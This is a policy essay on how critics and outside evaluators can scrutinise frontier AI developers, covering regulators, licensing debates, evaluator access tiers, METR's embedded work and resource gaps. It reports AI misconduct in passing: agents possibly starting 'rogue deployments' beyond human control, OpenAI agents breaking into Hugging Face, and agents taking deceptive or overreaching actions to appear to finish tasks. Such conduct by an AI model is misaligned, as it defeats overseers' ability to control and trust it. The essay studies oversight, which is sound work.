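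In 2026 the FTC opened a wider inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dated its start to that summer. The agency then sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing and privacy material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It also reportedly plans to seek testimony from their top executives. As of 1 October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

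A safety watchdog would want these documents, but the public may never see them, because federal law exempts material companies hand over in FTC investigations from freedom-of-information requests. Critics can't question the executives either. Critics' only formal chance to be heard comes if the company settles, when the FTC normally publishes the proposed order and invites comments for 30 days.

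Such an order can be severe. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) also mentions civil penalties as a possible result, though the FTC can usually collect those only if a company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule. The FTC must always identify an unfair or deceptive practice. If a developer accurately describes a dangerous model, there is no deception, so the agency would have to show that the release was unfair to consumers. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws.

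#### The EU AI Office

The strongest orders are available in Europe. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through its AI Office. The rules cover American developers that offer their models in the EU.

The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and the developer may have to provide access to the source code. It can then require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission does not license models. A developer must notify it that a model is powerful enough to fall under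 the strictest rules, but can release the model without waiting for approval.

Ordinary critics have no formal right to complain to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. The Act reserves that right for "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on such models. The more promising route is through a scientific panel of independent experts selected by the Commission. If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" setting out the facts and its reasons.

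A researcher who finds such a risk could therefore take the evidence to members of the panel. The researcher would have to persuade the panel to send an alert and then persuade the AI Office to act on it, because the Act allows but doesn't require the Commission to investigate after an alert. Neither step gives the researcher a hearing or a right to appeal. But the researcher would first make the scientific case to scientists who must be independent of AI developers, which is an advantage over the reactor hearings of the 1970s, where critics had to make theirs to a board of AEC employees.

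#### Permits for data centres and power plants

The closest equivalent to a reactor hearing is the permitting process for the data centres where developers train frontier models. These data centres can use as much electricity as a city, and they need planning permission, grid connections and often air-pollution permits for their own generators. People who live nearby can usually read the application, speak at a hearing and appeal.

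In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI began running gas turbines at its Colossus data centre without an air permit, treating them as temporary. After residents and environmental lawyers objected, the county health department held a public hearing, and in July 2025 it issued a permit for 15 turbines with limits on their emissions. As at Pilgrim, the critics got a hearing and some conditions while the plant kept running. They appealed the permit.

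Voters have gone further than the boards. In November 2026 they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. These local powers could slow AI development even though they concern noise, water, land and smoke. Calvert Cliffs similarly required the AEC to reconsider its licences because of effects other than radiation.

The comparison fails because one federal agency licensed every reactor, so one ruling affected them all, whereas thousands of local and state authorities issue permits for data centres. A developer that loses in one county can build in another. Congress may also weaken local challenges. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and set rules on who pays for data centres' electricity.

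Residents could not easily use a permit hearing to object to the model either. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the NRC did not have to consider whether restarting an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island would psychologically harm people nearby. The Court reasoned that NEPA covers effects closely tied to changes in the physical environment, and that the fear of an accident was too remote. Someone who argued that a new data centre would train a dangerous model would probably get the same answer.

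### Should critics ask for an AI licensing body?

Some officials and campaigners want government to start deciding whether AI models can be released. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who headed the White House's National Economic Council, said models should go through a process and be released only once they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Leadership Now Project, a business group, has since called for government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

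The strongest argument for such a body is that it would shift the burden of proof. At present, a critic who doubts a safety claim has to show that something is wrong, usually without the underlying data. Under a licensing law, the developer would have to submit the data and persuade the agency before release. The agency would also build up a file, some of which would eventually become public. Independent researchers found the danger of muraglitazar in a file like this.

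The FDA model in Hassett's comparison gives outsiders less of a role than it may seem to, though. Drug applications are largely confidential while the FDA considers them, and critics can't join as parties or cross-examine the company. They can speak briefly when the agency calls a public meeting of its advisers, and they can file a petition that it has to answer. An "FDA for AI" that worked this way would put the burden on developers but give critics a weaker position than UCS had. Critics who want a forum need to ask for hearing rights as well as licensing.

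Opponents of licensing argue that it would protect the largest developers. Compliance has a fixed cost, which a firm with billions in revenue can absorb more easily than a newcomer. Incumbents have also asked for licensing. In 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models. Airline regulation shows that the worry is reasonable. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American cities, and it admitted no new major airline in the four decades before deregulation.

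A high threshold would reduce this problem. California's disclosure law already exempts smaller developers from its main duties, and a licensing law could do the same. But the licensing law would then miss a smaller company that trained an equally dangerous model. Licensing could also make it very hard to release the most capable models with open weights, because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded if the agency later withdraws the licence.

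The other objection is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI companies influenced the June executive order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May after a campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, gave companies considerable influence over which models the scheme covers.

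Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) observe that even an order disclaiming any mandatory authority could not survive a few last-minute calls. Opponents of licensing can cite this as a sign of how developers would treat a real regulator. But it is also evidence against the status quo, since the companies exerted this influence without any licensing agency to capture.

Officials can also abuse discretion in the other direction. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* that the government could use the NSA's power to choose models against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The Fable 5 shutdown came ten days after the order. The government cited a security concern, so the shutdown doesn't prove his point, but officials made so little of their reasoning public that outsiders couldn't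 rule out a political motive.

Critics also accused the agencies behind the old precedents of capture. The AEC promoted nuclear power while licensing it. Until 1970 the Department of Agriculture registered pesticides for the same farmers it was supposed to help produce more. Critics of the FDA object that drug companies' fees now pay for much of its review work.

The AEC is the most useful of these cases because its bias was so plain. UCS could still put the AEC's experts under oath, and the Calvert Cliffs committee could take the agency before judges it didn't control. Those rights made even a captured agency useful to its critics. A licensing body without them would offer much less protection against capture, and critics might lose state disclosure rules in exchange for it. The Senate draft would combine the power to block a model with an override of state AI laws, which could include California's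 rule that developers must publish their safety frameworks and a similar New York rule that takes effect in January 2027.

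## Access to models on the developers' terms

Critics have no legal right to examine a frontier model, so anyone who wants more than a published summary usually has to ask the developer. In 2026 several developers agreed to give access, and a few evaluators now work inside the companies and study models before release. These evaluators can see more of an AI developer than Kendall and Ford saw of the AEC, but the developer decides who gets access and has a large say in what they see and publish.

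### What each level of access can test

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels, which differ in what evaluators can do with the model and how much the developer tells them about it.

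| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What evaluators can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with safeguards switched off | A list of safeguards and brief statements about internal tests | That a dangerous ability, or a way around the safeguards, exists | That none exists |
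| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also see the probabilities behind each answer and some internal signals, and train the model further on their own data | The methods and error margins of internal tests, and how well the safety filters perform | How likely a rare answer is, and whether more training brings out a hidden ability | Whether the developer's full test records support its published results |
| AL3 ("white-box") | Also see and change the model's internal calculations | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full reports of internal tests, and transcripts | Whether those records match the published claims, and whether the model's internals suggest deception | How staff use and monitor the model from day to day, unless staff also talk to them |

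An evaluator with black-box access can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model answers a certain question with usable instructions for a weapon once in every 100,000 tries. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 1 percent chance of seeing those instructions. If all 1,000 answers are harmless, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, which could still mean many failures in a product with millions of users. With grey-box access, the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to each successive piece of text. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of a particular dangerous answer, even if the model never produces it during the test. However, the evaluator still has to think of the question to ask and the dangerous answer to check.

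Outside evaluators need information from the developer as much as they need access to the model. OpenAI once told METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. METR could not check this because it did not have the full test reports.

Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Developers worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets or even help someone reconstruct the weights. The paper argues that developers can manage most of this risk by letting evaluators work through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the company's servers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, and the paper proposes three levels of access to fill the gap.

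Researchers who download an open-weight model can examine its internals without asking anyone, but they don't get the developer's training records or internal test results.

### Researchers without an invitation

Anyone can test a released model through an ordinary account, but the developer's terms of service may forbid the tests that matter most. Such terms commonly ban users from trying to get around a model's safeguards, which researchers must do to find out whether the safeguards work. If a researcher breaks the terms, the company can close the account or sue.

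US law adds to the uncertainty because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to use the Act against good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also may not cover a researcher who studies whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, since this is not computer security in the usual sense.

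A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and a large group of co-authors asked AI companies to offer two kinds. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. The technical promise is probably more valuable, because closing an account is easy for a company and ends the research at once.

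Companies can reasonably object that criminals would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and his co-authors suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, which would also stop a company from choosing only friendly critics. Even under a generous safe harbour, uninvited researchers could only question models already on sale and study their answers. They would still need an invitation to study an unreleased model or how a company uses its models internally.

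### The Frontier Risk Report

When companies invite METR to evaluate their models, it takes no payment, but they give it access to the models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal model and read the raw reasoning the model wrote before answering. Each company also gave METR unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the company was progressing.

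METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change considerably within months. These conclusions depended on models and monitoring that the public doesn't see, so no outsider could have reached them from system cards alone.

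The companies could decide which of their non-public information METR disclosed, but had no right to approve the report. METR called this an improvement on earlier contracts, some of which required it to submit reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR also said that it had not designed the project to hold companies to account. A company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and dropped out, perhaps because it expected a bad result. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note.

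METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Most careful writers would leave out such claims anyway. The lack of comparisons matters more, because a ranking can embarrass a company into improving. The Foundation Model Transparency Index could rank companies because it used information they had disclosed publicly.

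### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would have access to internal systems and could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access".

The contract negotiations went less smoothly. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. One of the sources said the proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently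 progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said familiar evaluators would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

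A right to redact can still give a company a lot of control, because what it considers a trade secret may be the best evidence of a risk. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

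The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is an example of these pressures. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits to OpenAI, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings but told readers that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a fear of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators after an accident.

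### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. The company has encouraged staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misbehaving models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

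Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- **Lowest tier:** Evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- **Middle tier:** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can dispute in public.
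- **Highest tier:** Evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. So far only METR is in this tier.

SecureBio is in a weak position for a watchdog. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason to avoid offending the company during that review.

Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the way bank regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. But in the United States, these examiners work for government agencies. A bank can't choose them or send them away, and it must show them its records. METR has none of this power. However, METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners generally have to keep theirs confidential.

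### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the companies' announcements.

| Assessor | What it will study | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
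| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards; a second study of OpenAI's monitoring, agreed only in outline | METR sets its own priorities within the access that the two sides agree |
| Transluce | Gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check that its models behave as intended | Access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
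| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor training and correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo will look for evidence that training rewarded models for undermining their developer, a question that black-box tests of the finished models could not settle. OpenAI will give Apollo training data, records of flagged behaviour, and versions of models saved at different points in training.

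OpenAI's rules on talking to staff are much tighter than Anthropic's. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

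These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and from employees who misunderstand something outside their own work. But they would also discourage the most useful kind of witness. An OpenAI manager who wanted to report censorship, as the Idaho safety manager did at the reactor hearings, could speak freely to Apollo only if OpenAI had put him on its list.

None of the four assessors can read Slack, the messaging system that OpenAI's staff use, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical obstacles or intellectual property. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The company said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist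 yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good choices and welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily. But he concludes that it falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The comparison seems fair, because an assessor that writes mainly for the developer's own researchers may make the models safer without telling the public much about them.

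### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the end of September, while still negotiating with assessors, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October it said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, including in work that involved an external evaluator (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*).

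The researchers gave a different account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

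OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces its full statement, in which the company says the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI did not specify the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

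Without that information, outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers may have disclosed something that any company would fire people for. Either way, the case could make employees more cautious, because they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. An employee who isn't sure what he may tell an evaluator will probably say less, even if he supports the evaluation. The AEC raised the same concern in 1972 when it transferred someone who had helped write the warning memo, but the reactor critics eventually got the memo and could judge it for themselves.

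### Is access on these terms worth having?

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI use, also with a lot of uncertainty. These figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

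An outsider would have struggled to produce that estimate. Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models the company had not yet released. Access also helped METR discount informal polls in which Anthropic employees had said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

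METR has also criticised the companies that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

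METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. His safety argument is plausible, but outsiders can't judge how far it applies without seeing what Anthropic removed.

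The Avandia analysis avoided this problem because the trial results were public, so other statisticians could reanalyse them and dispute the finding. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can do the same with METR's estimate, even though METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) argues that evidence outsiders can't check is a poor basis for safety standards. The AI field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so she thinks it can't yet rely on experts' private judgement.

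The other major objection is that evaluators depend on the developer. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A company that dislikes a report can invite someone else next time, while an evaluator that loses access to the main developers loses much of its purpose. An embedded evaluator gives up some of the freedom to speak that Kendall had in exchange for knowing more.

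Developers have an incentive to choose rigorous evaluators, because readers are unlikely to believe reports from a compliant one. This may explain why Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. But the incentive works only if readers can tell a rigorous report from a compliant one, and redactions make that harder.

Embedded evaluators may be most useful for guiding people with more power. METR's report on Anthropic includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A congressional committee could use the table to decide what to subpoena. The Oak Ridge scientists similarly helped the reactor critics, who had the right to question witnesses, by giving them a better idea of what to ask.

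### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The one-page document is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it doesn't specify how the evaluations should work. Each company can therefore choose its evaluator, limit the evaluator's access and redact the report while still complying with the accord.

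Critics can still cite the accord when they ask each company that signed it who its evaluator is and what that evaluator may publish. The FTC might also bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to have had an independent assessment.

But a vague promise can replace a more demanding one. OpenAI presented its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noted that the programme didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September and took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

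### Would compulsory audits make evaluators more independent?

Existing state laws do not require an audit. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how much they used third-party evaluators, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

More recent proposals would change different parts of the relationship. Illinois's SB 315 would do so most directly, by requiring frontier developers to undergo independent audits. California's SB 813, in its 2025 version, would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be optional, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, also from California, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but it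 would not itself require developers to hire one.

A legal duty would prevent a developer from refusing all evaluation or quietly leaving halfway through, but it would not by itself make the auditor independent. Publicly traded US companies have had to undergo financial audits since the 1930s, but they choose and pay their auditors. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to the companies they audited.

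Two federal bills would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The American AI Security Act would send models to the NSA before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Neither bill would help outside watchdogs much unless the agency published its findings. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before the new session begins in January 2027.

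An experiment with pollution audits suggests that a law could also change how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a group of factories, paid them from a common fund and arranged for others to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

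An AI audit law could copy the random assignment and the common fund, though only a handful of organisations are currently qualified to do the work. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector can test the same chimney and get a comparable number, but Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

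## Computing power, staff and data held by a few firms

An evaluator with a good contract still needs computers, skilled people and data. Nissen and Wolski did their Avandia reanalysis with only trial summaries from a website, some statistical training and a desk computer. GSK had already paid for the expensive part, giving the drug to thousands of patients and recording what happened to them.

The resources an outsider needs to check an AI developer's claim depend on the claim. If the developer says a released model can solve certain problems, the outsider can buy access and give the model the same problems. If the developer says a new training method made the model more honest, the outsider would have to train one version with the method and another without it, which takes far more computing power and a similar set of training data. If the developer says few users come to harm, the outsider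 needs records of users' conversations with the model.

### Computing power

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that most of this is for AI. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

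The four companies therefore plan to spend in one year about 10,000 times METR's commitments. The two sums aren't quite comparable, because the commitments may cover several years, METR is only one evaluator, and the companies also need data centres to serve their customers. But the main problem with the ratio is that checking costs less than building. Kendall and Ford found the weak assumption about fuel rods even though the reactor industry outspent them by at least 100,000 to one.

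The price of an actual test is a better guide. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes one of its own in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester chose 68 unsolved problems, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for their difficulty and interest. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language whose software can check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

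Epoch AI puts the cost of the Astra run at roughly $20,000, or 68 attempts at $300 each, but the real figure was probably closer to $37,000. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI measured the spending at an older model's prices, and attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch AI's further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, brought the number of solved problems to five and the total cost to more than $220,000.

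| Erdős problem | Attempts in which Astra solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A group that could afford only one attempt per problem would probably have missed some of these solutions, so an outsider with a small budget will tend to underestimate what a model can do.

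The test was still worth paying for because Epoch AI fixed the list of problems in advance and reported failures as well as successes. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce only their models' successes, so readers don't know how many problems a model tried. Doctors had similarly incomplete information because GSK had left trials unpublished.

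By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release that month of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Anyone can check a Lean proof with little computing power, however much it took to find. But no one can tell from a correct proof how often the model failed or how much computing power it used. The new solutions suggest that a test with a $300 limit is a poor guide to what a developer can achieve with its own computers.

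Outsiders struggle most with checks that involve training a model. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers in 2024 and found that they commonly had access to one to eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train most AI models). The team also trained a model with a billion weights on four GPUs in 18 days, but frontier models are far larger. Around that time, Princeton University bought 300 advanced GPUs for its language-model researchers. By 2025, xAI's Colossus data centre had about 200,000 GPUs.

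### Staff

Outside evaluators need staff who can tell whether a test was fair. A model may fail because it lacks an ability or because the evaluators set it up badly, and it may also cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to complete them. A high score therefore means little until someone has checked how the model got it.

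METR's budget has grown quickly. In 2024 it took in $13.6 million, almost all from donations, and spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay. These figures come from its tax filing, which the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica republishes in *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That October, METR announced about $17 million through a group of donors, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked for around $5 million for each of three areas of work. After raising $71 million, METR may now find it harder to hire people than to pay them. Its website lists 25 technical staff.

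Developers compete with outside evaluators for staff. The METR staff named in the filing earned about $142,000 to $244,000 in 2024, and none received more than about $275,000 including pay from a related organisation. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Earlier that year, according to the *New York Times*, Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

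Universities also attract a smaller share of new AI PhDs than they once did. Stanford's AI Index found that new AI PhDs in North America went to industry and academia in roughly equal numbers in 2011, but by 2022 about 71 percent went to industry and 20 percent to academia. The pay gap means that a watchdog can easily lose an experienced employee to a company it studies. It doesn't make outside evaluation impossible, because some people will accept lower pay to work on safety or to speak freely.

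A small organisation also has to protect what developers tell it. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later searched its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a developer that wanted to refuse access could cite such incidents. Evaluators therefore have to spend some of their limited money and staff on security. The reactor critics had little need to do this because they worked mostly from unclassified reports.

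### Data

More money would not get outsiders the data they lack. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. To reproduce the estimate, an outsider would need a random sample of conversations, OpenAI's definition of such signs, and the error rate of the software that searched for them. Only OpenAI has the full set of conversations, and it can't simply publish them because they are highly private.

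Outsiders usually can't search the training data to check whether a model had already seen a test's answers. Epoch AI got around this by choosing problems that nobody had solved. This works only for a while, because models trained later may have seen proofs published since then. Epoch AI plans to drop the problems with published proofs when it compares later models. By contrast, the trial summaries Nissen used remained just as useful years after GSK posted them.

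Outsiders can also collect their own data, though AI has made this harder. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without, and found that early-2025 tools slowed them down. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, some programmers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to work without it. Many others were using agents to work on several tasks at once, so time per task was no longer a good measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February calls the method unreliable for these reasons.

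### Is concentration new?

Few companies built reactors or made cigarettes, either. Four firms designed nearly all commercial US reactors, and seven executives represented the American tobacco industry at the 1994 congressional hearing. Earlier industries also employed most of the experts or paid for research. Cigarette makers funded scientists for decades through the Council for Tobacco Research. In the reactor dispute, the AEC owned the laboratories where the best-informed engineers worked and the crucial tests took place.

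Unlike these predecessors, AI critics rely on the product they are investigating. METR uses developers' models for its own research and engineering, and the companies provide a significant amount of this use for free. Kendall didn't need a reactor manufacturer's product to do his calculations. An evaluator that fell out with a developer could still buy access to its released models, but Epoch AI's bill shows that one large study can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Evaluators may also use one model to grade another. If both come from the same company, they may share a flaw that the grader misses.

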